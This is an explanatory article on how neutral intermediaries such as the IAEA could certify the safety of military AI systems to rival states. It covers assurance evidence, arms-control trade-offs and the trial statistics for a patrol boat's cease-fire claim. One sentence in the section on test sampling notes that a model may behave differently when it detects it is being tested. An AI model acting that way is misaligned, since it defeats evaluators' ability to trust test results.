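# Neutral third parties as certifiers of military AI safety between rival states

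## The problem of showing a rival that a military AI system is safe

Third-party certification of military AI is a proposed form of arms control. A state would let an outside body examine evidence about one of its military AI systems, and the body would then tell a rival state only whether an agreed statement about the system's safety holds. The proposal draws on civilian audits of AI models and on nuclear and chemical arms control, where inspectors have had to confirm single facts about secret objects and sites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as any AI system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. This includes drones that choose their own route or target, and software that sorts intelligence or suggests actions to a commander.

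The owner is the state whose system is examined, and the rival is the state that wants assurance about it. In practice each state would probably be both, since neither is likely to open its systems without getting something in return. The intermediary is the body that examines the evidence, or oversees its examination, and reports a verdict to the rival in a statement called the certificate. The certificate confirms or denies a safety claim, which is a precise statement about behaviour that a test can support or refute, such as that a drone breaks off its attack within two seconds of losing contact with its operator.

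An international organisation could act as intermediary, with inspectors who answer to its member states. A laboratory in a neutral state could run or witness the tests for two governments that would refuse each other access. An independent auditor, such as a company or non-profit that examines AI systems professionally, could do the same work under contract.

### What the evidence consists of

Assurance evidence is the test results, simulations, safety arguments and operating records offered to show that a system behaves safely. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, gives a detailed public account of it. The evidence can be organised into an assurance case, which starts with a broad claim, such as that a vehicle is safe for a given mission, and breaks it into narrower claims until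 concrete evidence can support each one. An assurance case also records "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false, and the answers to them.

The supporting evidence comes from several sources. Testers combine real vehicles in real places with people in simulators and computer-modelled forces. They may try the autonomy software on a stand-in aircraft before using it on the real one. For some components, engineers can attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every possible state. The department considers this strong evidence where it works, but expensive for large systems and sometimes unsuitable for systems that interact with the physical world in complex ways. Adversarial testers act as the enemy and look for weaknesses. Testing continues after the military accepts the system, so the evidence also comes to include records from the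 field.

*JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, similarly requires developers to demonstrate performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also analyse how the system could fail and report every remaining known vulnerability to the official responsible for the risk. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Pentagon's AI office and the research organisation MITRE, have proposed an assurance framework built around explicit claims, which would suit an intermediary because it would provide specific claims to judge.

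No file of this kind proves that a system is safe. The Department of Defense points out that testers would have to show that hazards are absent, which is much harder than showing that something is present. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI may bring risks that are difficult to quantify in an aircraft's overall safety case. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, states that assurance gives confidence but never a guarantee. A good file therefore includes failures, because, as the same document notes, evaluators who have found no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough.

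### Why an owner would want a rival to believe it

The risk of accidents is the clearest reason to show a rival that a military AI system is safe. Even with highly trained operators, the Department of Defense loses several people and millions of dollars' worth of equipment to accidents every year, and an autonomous system removes the operator as a separate layer of protection. A rival whose ships share a strait with such systems has reason to worry, and the owner has reason to address that worry because nervous crews are more likely to fire early.

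A rival may also misread a malfunction as an attack. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that a state will sound more credible when it blames an incident on a flaw it has already disclosed. This is plausible, but they offer no case in which it has worked. A certificate would help less than full disclosure, because it could establish that the owner had tested for unintended attacks but would not identify the fault behind a particular incident.

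A third motive comes from competition. If each side thinks that the other is skipping tests, careful testing looks like a disadvantage. The Pentagon set out this reasoning in its January AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), telling its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, set up a board with power to waive non-statutory requirements, and asked for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated the message in a speech (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The pressure has continued. In June President Trump directed the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial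 intelligence*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) describes the timetable for a new command.

If each side could credibly assure the other that its systems were safe, both would have less reason to cut corners. The same memorandum is also a reason for doubt, because a ministry that regards its own testers as an obstacle will not readily invite outside testers.

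### Why the raw results are dangerous to hand over

A target-recognition system might mistake buses for missile launchers when the sun is low and the road is wet. A test report listing its error rates by angle and light would help the owner's engineers fix it, but it would also help a rival decide when to move its launchers and what to park beside them. Results can also expose performance limits, such as the range at which a sensor stops recognising a ship or the number of drones that a defence can track. They would also show a rival which changes to the system's input to try. The Department of Defense notes that small, clever changes to the input can fool machine-learning components, and that opponents can jam or falsify the data links on which autonomous systems depend.

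More thorough testing finds more failures, so sharing the full results with a rival reveals more of the system's weaknesses. The owner could leave out the failures, but then the rival would have no reason to believe the rest of the results.

Shoker and colleagues note that even allies hesitate to exchange information that may reveal the inner workings of a military capability. They suggest that states could share evaluation results instead, because these describe what a model does with less risk of revealing how it was built. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a general-purpose language model, but it helps little with a target-recognition system, because the system's behaviour is the information that is dangerous to reveal.

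Secrecy also hinders a state's evaluation of its own systems. The Department of Defense lists classification as an obstacle to sharing test data between its own teams, and expects some contractors to withhold key data from government evaluators as proprietary. A state may therefore lack some of the evidence a rival would want an intermediary to see.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Access that would show compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. Scholars of arms control call this the transparency–security trade-off, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists it among the challenges of checking agreements on AI. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the standard formal treatment, models a state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it and can respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. Here, the first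 state corresponds to the AI system's owner and the second to the rival.

Write τ (tau) for openness, measured as the probability that the rival detects cheating in a given period. Openness has to be high enough that the owner would rather comply than cheat, which happens when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side measures the owner's temptation to cheat. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success leaves the owner better off by G than punishment would. The left-hand side is what the owner stands to lose by cheating. S is the surplus that a deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting, and the bracket is the probability that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitoring catches it first. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. τ_min is the lowest level of openness that satisfies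 the condition.

Security sets an upper limit. Openness gives the rival military information and so raises what it could expect from a conflict. Beyond some level, τ_max, the rival would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and an owner who foresees this refuses to open up that far. If the rival can reach τ_min with its own spies and satellites, the two can make a deal without any cooperation in monitoring. Otherwise a deal exists only if

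τ_min ≤ τ_max

In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases show how security concerns can limit the inspections states will accept. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a weakness Britain could tolerate only while other countries did not know about it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then found that it could not accept them itself. The treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the access and the Soviet leadership decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its defences.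 Because Coe and Vaynman chose these cases and inferred motives from archives and memoirs, their evidence shows that the trade-off between verification and security mattered in those talks, but not how often it is decisive.

None of the cases involves software, but military AI looks difficult by the same criteria. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when a capability is small, quick to produce, possible to make at many sites or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when other secrets lie close to it. AI software fits most of that description. Inspectors also can't simply work around the secret parts, as they might at a missile factory, because the secret record of the system's failures is a large part of the evidence they need.

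The model needs adjusting to fit a safety claim. Cheating would mean fielding a system that fails the claim while presenting it as one that passes, in order to gain speed or a more aggressive weapon. Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful cheating becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants others to see its strength. No state would advertise an unsafe system, so monitoring has to detect more of the cheating, and τ_min rises.

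### What an intermediary could change

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would receive the necessary access and reveal only whether the state was complying. They write that, in principle, this avoids the trade-off altogether. Their equations do not include the monitor, but it is easy to add. When there is no monitor, whatever the rival sees both exposes cheating and gives away secrets. A monitor would separate these effects, because the chance of catching a false claim would depend on what the monitor sees, while the upper limit would depend only on what reaches the rival.

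Invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that peace offers the two states 100 units of value to divide, and that conflict without monitoring would give the rival 70 and the owner 20, with 10 destroyed. Successful cheating would raise the owner's value from conflict to 80. Each attempt costs 1 unit and has a one-in-ten chance of success, δ is 0.99, and the rival can detect nothing unaided. Full openness shifts 20 units of conflict value from the owner to the rival, and partial openness shifts a proportionate amount. Then τ_min is about 0.57 and τ_max about 0.25, and no deal is possible. If an intermediary cuts the shift from 20 units to 5, τ_max rises to 1 and τ_min falls to about 0.47, so a wide range of deals becomes possible. An intermediary that let through half of what direct access would reveal, a shift of 10 units, would put the two states right at the threshold for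 a deal.

That last figure matters because intermediaries leak. The rival may recruit an inspector or break into a computer, and the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq. For the owner, an intermediary under the rival's control is no better than the rival, and may be worse if the owner has shown the intermediary more than it would have shown the rival.

The rival worries instead that the intermediary might find a failure and keep quiet about it. In the same example, suppose the rival expects an honest report of a failure only 60 per cent of the time. The examination would then have to catch about 81 per cent of false claims, up from 47, to deter the owner equally well. If the rival expected an honest report less than half the time, even a perfect examination would not be enough. Secrecy makes this problem harder to solve, because a rival that sees only a verdict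 cannot check the work behind it. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, a short study from an online research sprint, find that institutional bodies play a disproportionate part in inspections between adversaries, and infer that institutional credibility matters. This fits the argument, but the evidence is limited and concerns older kinds of weapon.

### Three ways of handling the evidence

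How much leaks, and how much the rival can believe, depends partly on where the evidence goes.

The owner can give the evidence to the intermediary, whose experts can then study the files at length, repeat the analysis and notice what is missing. But the owner's secrets are then stored on someone else's computers and known to people it does not command, for as long as those secrets stay useful.

The system's owner can instead show the evidence on its own premises. Experts visit under managed access, meaning agreed limits such as covered equipment and fixed routes, and the files never leave. They can also inspect the weapon itself. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes third-party inspection among its proposals for checking systems such as military drones. The owner gives up far less this way, but it also controls the building and the machines,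 so the visitors need a way to tell whether they are seeing the real system and the complete results.

The newest approach is to process the evidence where nobody can read it. The owner loads its data into a protected computer, which runs a test program that both sides have approved and releases only the verdict. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. People would have fewer opportunities to leak those secrets, but both governments would have to trust the hardware and the program instead, and each has intelligence services that specialise in subverting such systems.

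### What exists in December 2026

No two rival states have publicly agreed to have a neutral third party certify that their military AI is safe. The closest existing arrangements are national test rules and work among allies, such as the certification standard for responsible AI that a NATO board was developing when the UK issued *JSP 936 Part 1*. A US-led political declaration from 2023 on responsible military use of AI is voluntary, and talks between the United States and China on AI have not produced an inspection system. Nuclear arms control, which might serve as a model, has also weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that neither arms control diplomacy nor its technical methods are ready for military AI. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts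 can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that would reveal harmful behaviour before it happens.

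## Choosing a safety claim that an outsider can check

For example, a navy might operate an armed uncrewed patrol boat in a strait it shares with a rival navy. Software steers the boat and aims its gun, while an operator on shore supervises by radio. The navy could assure its rival that the boat will cease fire within ten seconds of losing its link to the operator. This matters to the rival because nobody can call off a boat that keeps shooting after its radio fails. In March 2022, an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan in what India described as an accident. Wallin and Reddie (2023) warn in *Time to Act* that AI in targeting and early warning could make such close calls more common.

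A suitable claim is precise and testable, addresses something the rival fears, and can be checked while revealing little else. The boat's claim can meet these conditions, but only after some rewording.

### Making the claim precise

The two governments would first have to agree when the link counts as lost and when the ten seconds begin. "Cease fire" could mean that no round leaves the gun, or only that the boat chooses no new target. An exception for self-defence could make the claim meaningless if the boat's own software decides what counts as an attack. A workable version might define the link as lost once a second passes without a valid operator signal, and require that from ten seconds later no round leaves the gun until an operator reconnects and orders it to fire. This still has a gap, because a weak link that returns every nine seconds would keep restarting the clock. Each trial also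 has to begin with the gun firing, since a boat that isn't firing passes automatically.

Military requirements often lack this precision. The Department of Defense warns its testers that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. US policy, for instance, demands "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the United States described this phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the setting. The vagueness may be sensible policy, but it means no test could refute a claim that a system meets the requirement.

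In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with two requirements that an outsider could check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would need a way to intervene or end an attack, and that the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires something close to the boat's claim. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. But President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Two rivals would do better to write their own definitions into an agreement than to cite a national rule that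 one of them can change.

### What the promise itself gives away

Even before anyone tests the safety claim about the boat, a rival can learn from it that, if the claim is true, jamming the radio link can disable the gun in about ten seconds.

That is a real military disadvantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be useful where communications are poor or absent. Just Security describes two weapons that already work this way: the Russian V2U attack drone can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator link, and earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a chosen target after losing contact.

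The owner could limit the promise to peacetime patrols, when an accidental clash would do the most political damage and the boat has the least need to fight through jamming. The rival would then need to know how the owner switches the boat to its wartime setting, and would lose the assurance just as a crisis became serious. The promise also reveals how the boat reacts to jamming, but a rival can learn that by jamming the boat and watching, so the owner may be giving up a secret that would not have lasted long.

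### Claims about behaviour and claims about process

"The boat ceases fire within ten seconds" is a claim about behaviour. A process claim is about what the owner did: it carried out the agreed tests, recorded every run, let an independent team attack the system and had a named official accept the remaining risk. An intermediary can check much of this from plans, logs and interviews, without learning where the system fails.

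Experts from rival states have already agreed on some matters of process. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts settled on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), recommends testing before each move to a different operating environment and using adversarial testers, or "red teams". It also asks states to consider publishing their documentation standards, criteria for how rigorous tests must be and scales for the severity of accidents. The practices do not bind any government, but negotiators could use them as a starting list.

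A process claim is weak evidence of safety because an unsafe system can go through every required step. The Department of Defense describes an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network that had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. A team of experts then applied another method of hazard analysis and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. A certificate issued after the mandatory reviews would have been accurate about the steps completed, but it would have misled anyone who used it to judge the risk.

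Required processes also have gaps. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. If the patrol boat had learned its tactics by reinforcement, its owner could not cite that manual for an established test. A process also depends on the people who carry it out. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

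Some safety properties, however, exist only in the procedures people follow. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly complete an attack alone, although its operators must approve each strike. A test of the drone might show only that it can attack without approval. The approval requirement comes partly from the operators' orders, so an intermediary would have to examine those too.

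### Five candidate claims

The table compares the claim about the boat with four others that a rival might want. The judgements about secrets and value are estimates, since no two states have tried to certify any of these claims.

| Safety claim | Test required | Secret exposed | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human must authorise any use of nuclear weapons | Trace every route by which a launch order can travel, inspect procedures and run drills | Layout and speed of nuclear command, and who can give the order | Very high, but the claim does not cover AI that advises the human |
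| The boat ceases fire within ten seconds of losing its operator link | Cut, jam and weaken the link while the gun fires, and time the last round | That jamming silences the gun, and how the boat detects a lost link | High in shared waters |
| The boat stays inside a geographic limit | Send it towards the boundary with correct, missing and false navigation signals | Patrol area, quality of backup navigation and weakness to false signals | High near a border, though the rival can see many violations itself |
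| The boat rejects forged commands | Have skilled attackers try to take control, with access to the radio and software | Design of the link, and any flaw that would let an attacker take over | Moderate; it guards against a third party starting a fight |
| The system mistakes civilian vessels for warships in fewer than 1 per cent of cases | Show it unfamiliar sensor recordings, including bad weather and disguises | Sensor limits, blind spots and the features it uses to recognise ships | High if the recordings resemble real patrols, otherwise low |

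The claim that a human must authorise any nuclear launch is the most important one and the hardest to test. The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the Arms Control Association points out that it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. To confirm compliance with such a ban, inspectors would have to examine the most secret system a state owns and show that nothing in it can bypass the human. Even if the claim is true, the human may be relying on bad information. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it.

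CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes shared tests for AI in early-warning systems in *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, which would address that fear more directly. It also recognises that states may keep systems that perform poorly out of the tests. Rivals would therefore need to agree which systems a claim covers, so that a state could not submit only its best system and deploy the others.

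The wording of a safety claim about target identification can keep some sensitive information from the rival. A system can mistake a ferry for a warship, or it can fail to recognise a warship. The rival mainly needs assurance about the first error, and it could exploit the second. If the claim covers only the first error, the verdict does not reveal the second, although the intermediary may still see evidence of it in the files.

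The boat's claim has an engineering advantage over the others because the owner can build a simple timer that cuts power to the firing mechanism when valid signals stop, whatever the AI is doing. The Department of Defense recommends isolating critical software from the rest. With this design, an intermediary could focus on the timer, the radio receiver and the wiring without examining the target-recognition software. The boat must still be able to reject forged commands, because a forged "operator present" signal would keep the gun powered.

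### How many trials it takes

A single demonstration would tell the rival very little. Suppose the boat fails to stop in time in a fraction p of link losses. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, the probability that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence choose n so that a boat with failure rate p would get through by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

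(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, the boat must complete 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 per cent it must complete 2,995, and for 0.01 per cent 29,956. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. At 20 minutes each, 299 trials would take about 100 hours and 2,995 about 1,000 hours, which a navy could manage with several boats and a gun that fires blanks.

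These figures apply only if no trial fails. If the plan permits one failure, the 1 per cent claim needs 473 trials. The testers must fix the plan beforehand. If the owner could repeat the 299-trial series in private, even a boat that fails 1 per cent of the time would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The behaviour claim therefore needs an accompanying process claim that the owner reported every run.

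The owner also risks failing the trials with a boat that satisfies the claim. A boat with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even at 0.1 per cent, it would fail the series about one time in four. An owner worried about a public failure will want a boat much safer than the claim requires, or a looser claim.

The two governments cannot use statistics to decide which p to accept. If a crisis produced 100 link losses a week among boats that were firing, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about one runaway boat a week, and 0.1 per cent about one every ten weeks. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe enough until society has settled how much risk it will accept. They contrast military AI with nuclear power, for which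 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. They also warn that talk of an arms race weakens such limits. Two rival states have no common public to settle the question, so their negotiators would have to, and both sides might prefer a lenient figure that their existing boats can meet.

### Why the trials may mislead

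The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but sea trials rarely are. Suppose the navy runs 299 trials, 23 a day for 13 days. If each day's weather, crew and radio conditions entirely determined that day's results, the series would contain only 13 independent trials and would support a failure rate below about 21 per cent, not 1 per cent. Real trials would fall between these extremes. The Department of Defense notes that repeating an identical trial gives some information about variability but does not show how a system will perform across the conditions it may meet.

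The department lists weather, terrain, sun angle, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions among those conditions, and estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Testers have to sample from these combinations, and the result applies only to the mixture they sample.

Suppose the boat fails 20 per cent of the time under heavy jamming and never otherwise. If jamming occurs in 1 per cent of trials, the boat's overall failure rate is 0.2 per cent and it has a 55 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. If jamming affects a quarter of link losses in a real confrontation, the failure rate there is 5 per cent. The certificate would therefore have to state the test conditions, which raises the separate problem of wording a verdict without revealing secrets.

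Thousands of simulated runs cost little, but they all share the simulator's mistakes. A program that represents every lost link as a clean break will never reveal that a flickering signal restarts the boat's timer. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* calls for test conditions as close as possible to actual use, and for testers to explain how they will validate any simulation, especially where an enemy will try to deceive the system. It acknowledges that militaries may have to supplement scarce operational data with synthetic data. Scarce data is a worse problem for target recognition than for the timer, because a navy can break its own radio link whenever it likes but can't arrange the rival's warships for photographs.

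An independent intermediary could improve the sample by choosing trials the owner has not prepared for. The Department of Defense similarly requires its own operational testers to use data that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, and stays hidden from the developers. Hidden cases make it harder to tune a system to the test, but they do not prevent a model from behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested.

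### When an enemy looks for the failures

Random trials measure how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, but in war an adversary will be trying. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, and the department requires testing against adversaries who adapt.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent across a billion equally likely combinations of conditions still leaves a million combinations in which the system fails. An enemy needs to find only one that it can reproduce, and can then use it every time. The rival could therefore learn almost nothing about the failure rate under attack from the rate measured in trials. For the patrol boat, the rival would want the gun to stop because the boat might be shooting at it. The likely attacker is instead a third party that wants the two navies to fight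 and sends brief false signals to keep the gun powered.

Testers can search for failures by running the boat near the limits of its performance and by hiring people to attack it. The result might be that ten specialists with the design documents and six weeks could not keep the boat firing after a link loss. This is useful evidence of resistance to attack, but it gives no failure rate and depends heavily on the specialists' skill. A rival with better attackers may find it unconvincing. Certifiers need both random trials to test for problems from radio faults and bad weather, and a directed search to test for sabotage.

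### Whether test methods can be shared safely

Wallin and Reddie argue that states can disclose how they test AI without disclosing what makes it effective. Neural networks share a basic structure, so a testing technique developed for medical diagnosis may also work for intelligence analysis. AI companies publish safety research while guarding their model designs and training data, and Wallin and Reddie think governments could do the same.

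The Pentagon's own conduct supports the view that general test methods can be shared. It has cleared for public release its guide to testing autonomous systems, its operational test manual, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). By the same standard, the instruction to jam the patrol boat's link and record when it fires its last shot could be disclosed.

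To judge the boat, an intermediary must know which frequencies the testers jammed, how strong the interference was and how the boat recognised a valid signal, all of which would help an attacker. A rival that captured a boat could also use the published test method to look for its weaknesses. Wallin and Reddie concede that detailed specifications may be closely tied to performance, and recommend cooperating on broad principles instead. But they observe that broad requirements, such as compliance with international law, lack the rigorous definitions that testing needs.

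The boat's claim partly avoids this difficulty because the boat's timer has little to do with how well it fights. But someone still has to choose the hidden trials. If the owner chooses them, it can avoid the boat's weak points. The rival could contribute some, but a trial built around a particular jamming technique would reveal to the owner that the rival has it.

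## International organisations as recipients of the evidence

An international organisation could hold both sides' secrets. The patrol boat's owner would give it the test file, and the rival would give it jamming trials that the rival does not want the owner to trace. The organisation could mix those trials with its own so the owner would not know which came from the rival.

The closest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

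### How IAEA safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. Each state signs an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually based on a standard text from the early 1970s. It then declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and reports every change. Inspectors can check fairly directly whether the declaration is correct, but they find it much harder to tell whether the state left something out. An intermediary reading a file of test results would have the same difficulty.

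Inspectors visit the declared sites, compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and measure their radiation. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so the agency has an unbroken record, which it calls continuity of knowledge, and does not have to measure everything again. Most states have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit other places at short notice, under managed access if the state asks for it.

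Inspectors also take samples of material and wipe surfaces for particles. The agency analyses some samples in its own laboratory near Vienna and sends others to laboratories in member states, with a code in place of the country's name. An AI certifier could withhold the country's name in the same way for simple data, since an analyst who times gunshots does not need to know whose gun it is. This would work less well for a sensor recording that shows a recognisable coastline.

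The agency proposes each inspector by name, and the state may refuse or later withdraw its acceptance. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its 35-state Board of Governors. The owner of a military AI system would insist on a similar right for fear of spies among the examiners, but it could also use the right to remove the examiners most likely to find a failure.

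The IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. Its staff may pass such information only to the director general and to colleagues who need it for their duties. The additional protocol published by the UK government (2018) repeats this duty and states that the agency should check no more than its purpose requires. Some states have matching domestic rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the companies it regulates to show authorised IAEA representatives classified information relevant to an inspection. An owner's government could write a similar rule for AI test files, so that its officials could cooperate without breaking secrecy law.

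Other members learn much less than the inspectors. Each year the agency gives the Board its conclusions, for example that a state's declared material remained in peaceful use, but not the underlying measurements. It can also decline to reach a conclusion. Fifteen states still have an old form of agreement that exempts them from most reporting and inspection, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about them. An AI certifier would need the same option when the owner has shown it too little to judge.

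When a state is in dispute with the agency, the Board receives longer reports, which do not stay secret. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) shows that journalists read a confidential report on Iran on 13 November 2026, the day the agency circulated it. An owner should assume that anything sent to the Board's 35 governments will reach its rival.

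### Where the precedent stops

The International Atomic Energy Agency's ordinary safeguards verify that nuclear material is used peacefully and do not examine weapons. The standard agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. The recognised nuclear powers open only civilian sites to inspection. The agency came closer to examining weapons in the Trilateral Initiative, a project with the United States and Russia to confirm facts about weapon material without seeing secret details, but it never led to inspections.

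An AI system's test results could also show an enemy how to beat it, whereas knowing how much enriched uranium a state has does not help an enemy counter weapons made from it. The IAEA's experience therefore shows that rivals can accept common procedures for declarations, visits and staff secrecy, but not that they would reveal the weaknesses of their current weapons to a similar organisation.

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort, while it predicts that rules on computing in data centres will become verifiable in that time. The weapons ratings apply to detailed rules on how mobile devices behave in use. Certifying one property from a series of tests is a smaller task, although the political objections are much the same.

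### Whether states give more to organisations that keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied a related choice in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. A government may learn from a spy or a satellite that another state has a hidden nuclear plant. Publishing the evidence would put pressure on that state, but it would also reveal how the government found out. Carnegie and Carson argue that the government can avoid most of this exposure by giving the evidence to an organisation that can protect it and act on it.

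They tested the argument with new data on the intelligence that states gave the IAEA, and with an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

Part of that change may have other causes. In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson say they compare the periods before and after an organisation adopts a system for keeping secrets, and note that such reforms tend to follow political shocks. The IAEA began to rely more on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had hidden a huge weapons programme from inspectors (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). That discovery gave governments a new reason to share intelligence, regardless of how secure the agency was, and the end of the Cold War changed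 which states wanted a bomb.

The process that Carnegie and Carson describe is close to certification. The organisation locks the evidence away, its experts compare it with other sources, and it publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. It needs secure storage and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement to do this. They also explain why a state can't just edit the evidence and publish it without the organisation, because everyone knows the state has a stake in the outcome, and the edited version lacks the details they would need to judge it.

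But Carnegie and Carson's nuclear study is about intelligence on other states, and an owner would be handing over evidence about itself. They expect states to withhold anything that incriminates them or their friends, and they point out that an organisation usually cannot know what it has not received. Failed test runs are incriminating in this way. Owners have a reason to use the organisation if their results are good, and to stay away or send an incomplete file if they are bad.

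Carnegie and Carson's work on trade is closer to the owner's position. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to reveal its companies' costs, saying that disclosure would help their competitors. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting real secrets or hiding a violation. They report that governments disclosed more commercial secrets after the World Trade Organization tightened its confidentiality rules. If this carries over to weapons, a trusted organisation would be useful even when an owner refuses to use it, because the owner could no longer give secrecy as its reason. But the stakes in a trade dispute are much lower, so this is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would do.

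Carnegie and Carson found in interviews with officials that leaks of sensitive information are rare and that small, specialised offices protect it best. One official admitted, however, that member states expect a few governments known for cyber-espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson still consider such a system worthwhile because it keeps out everyone else. This is little reassurance for military AI, since the few governments able to break in include the most likely rivals.

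### When the inspectors need intelligence

The rival would often know something useful about the owner's system. If the rival's navy had recorded the patrol boat firing 20 seconds after losing its link, the rival would want the certifier to investigate, and the certifier would want the recording.

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that inspectors and intelligence agencies need each other. Agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while states accept international inspectors as legitimate and let them in to check. He considers sharing intelligence critical to effective verification, but warns that an agency may expose its source and that inspectors who depend on an agency may start to serve its purposes as well as their own.

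The United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to verify that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid what it could, and according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), the inspectors' successes depended on leads such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. Many of the inspectors were experts on loan from governments.

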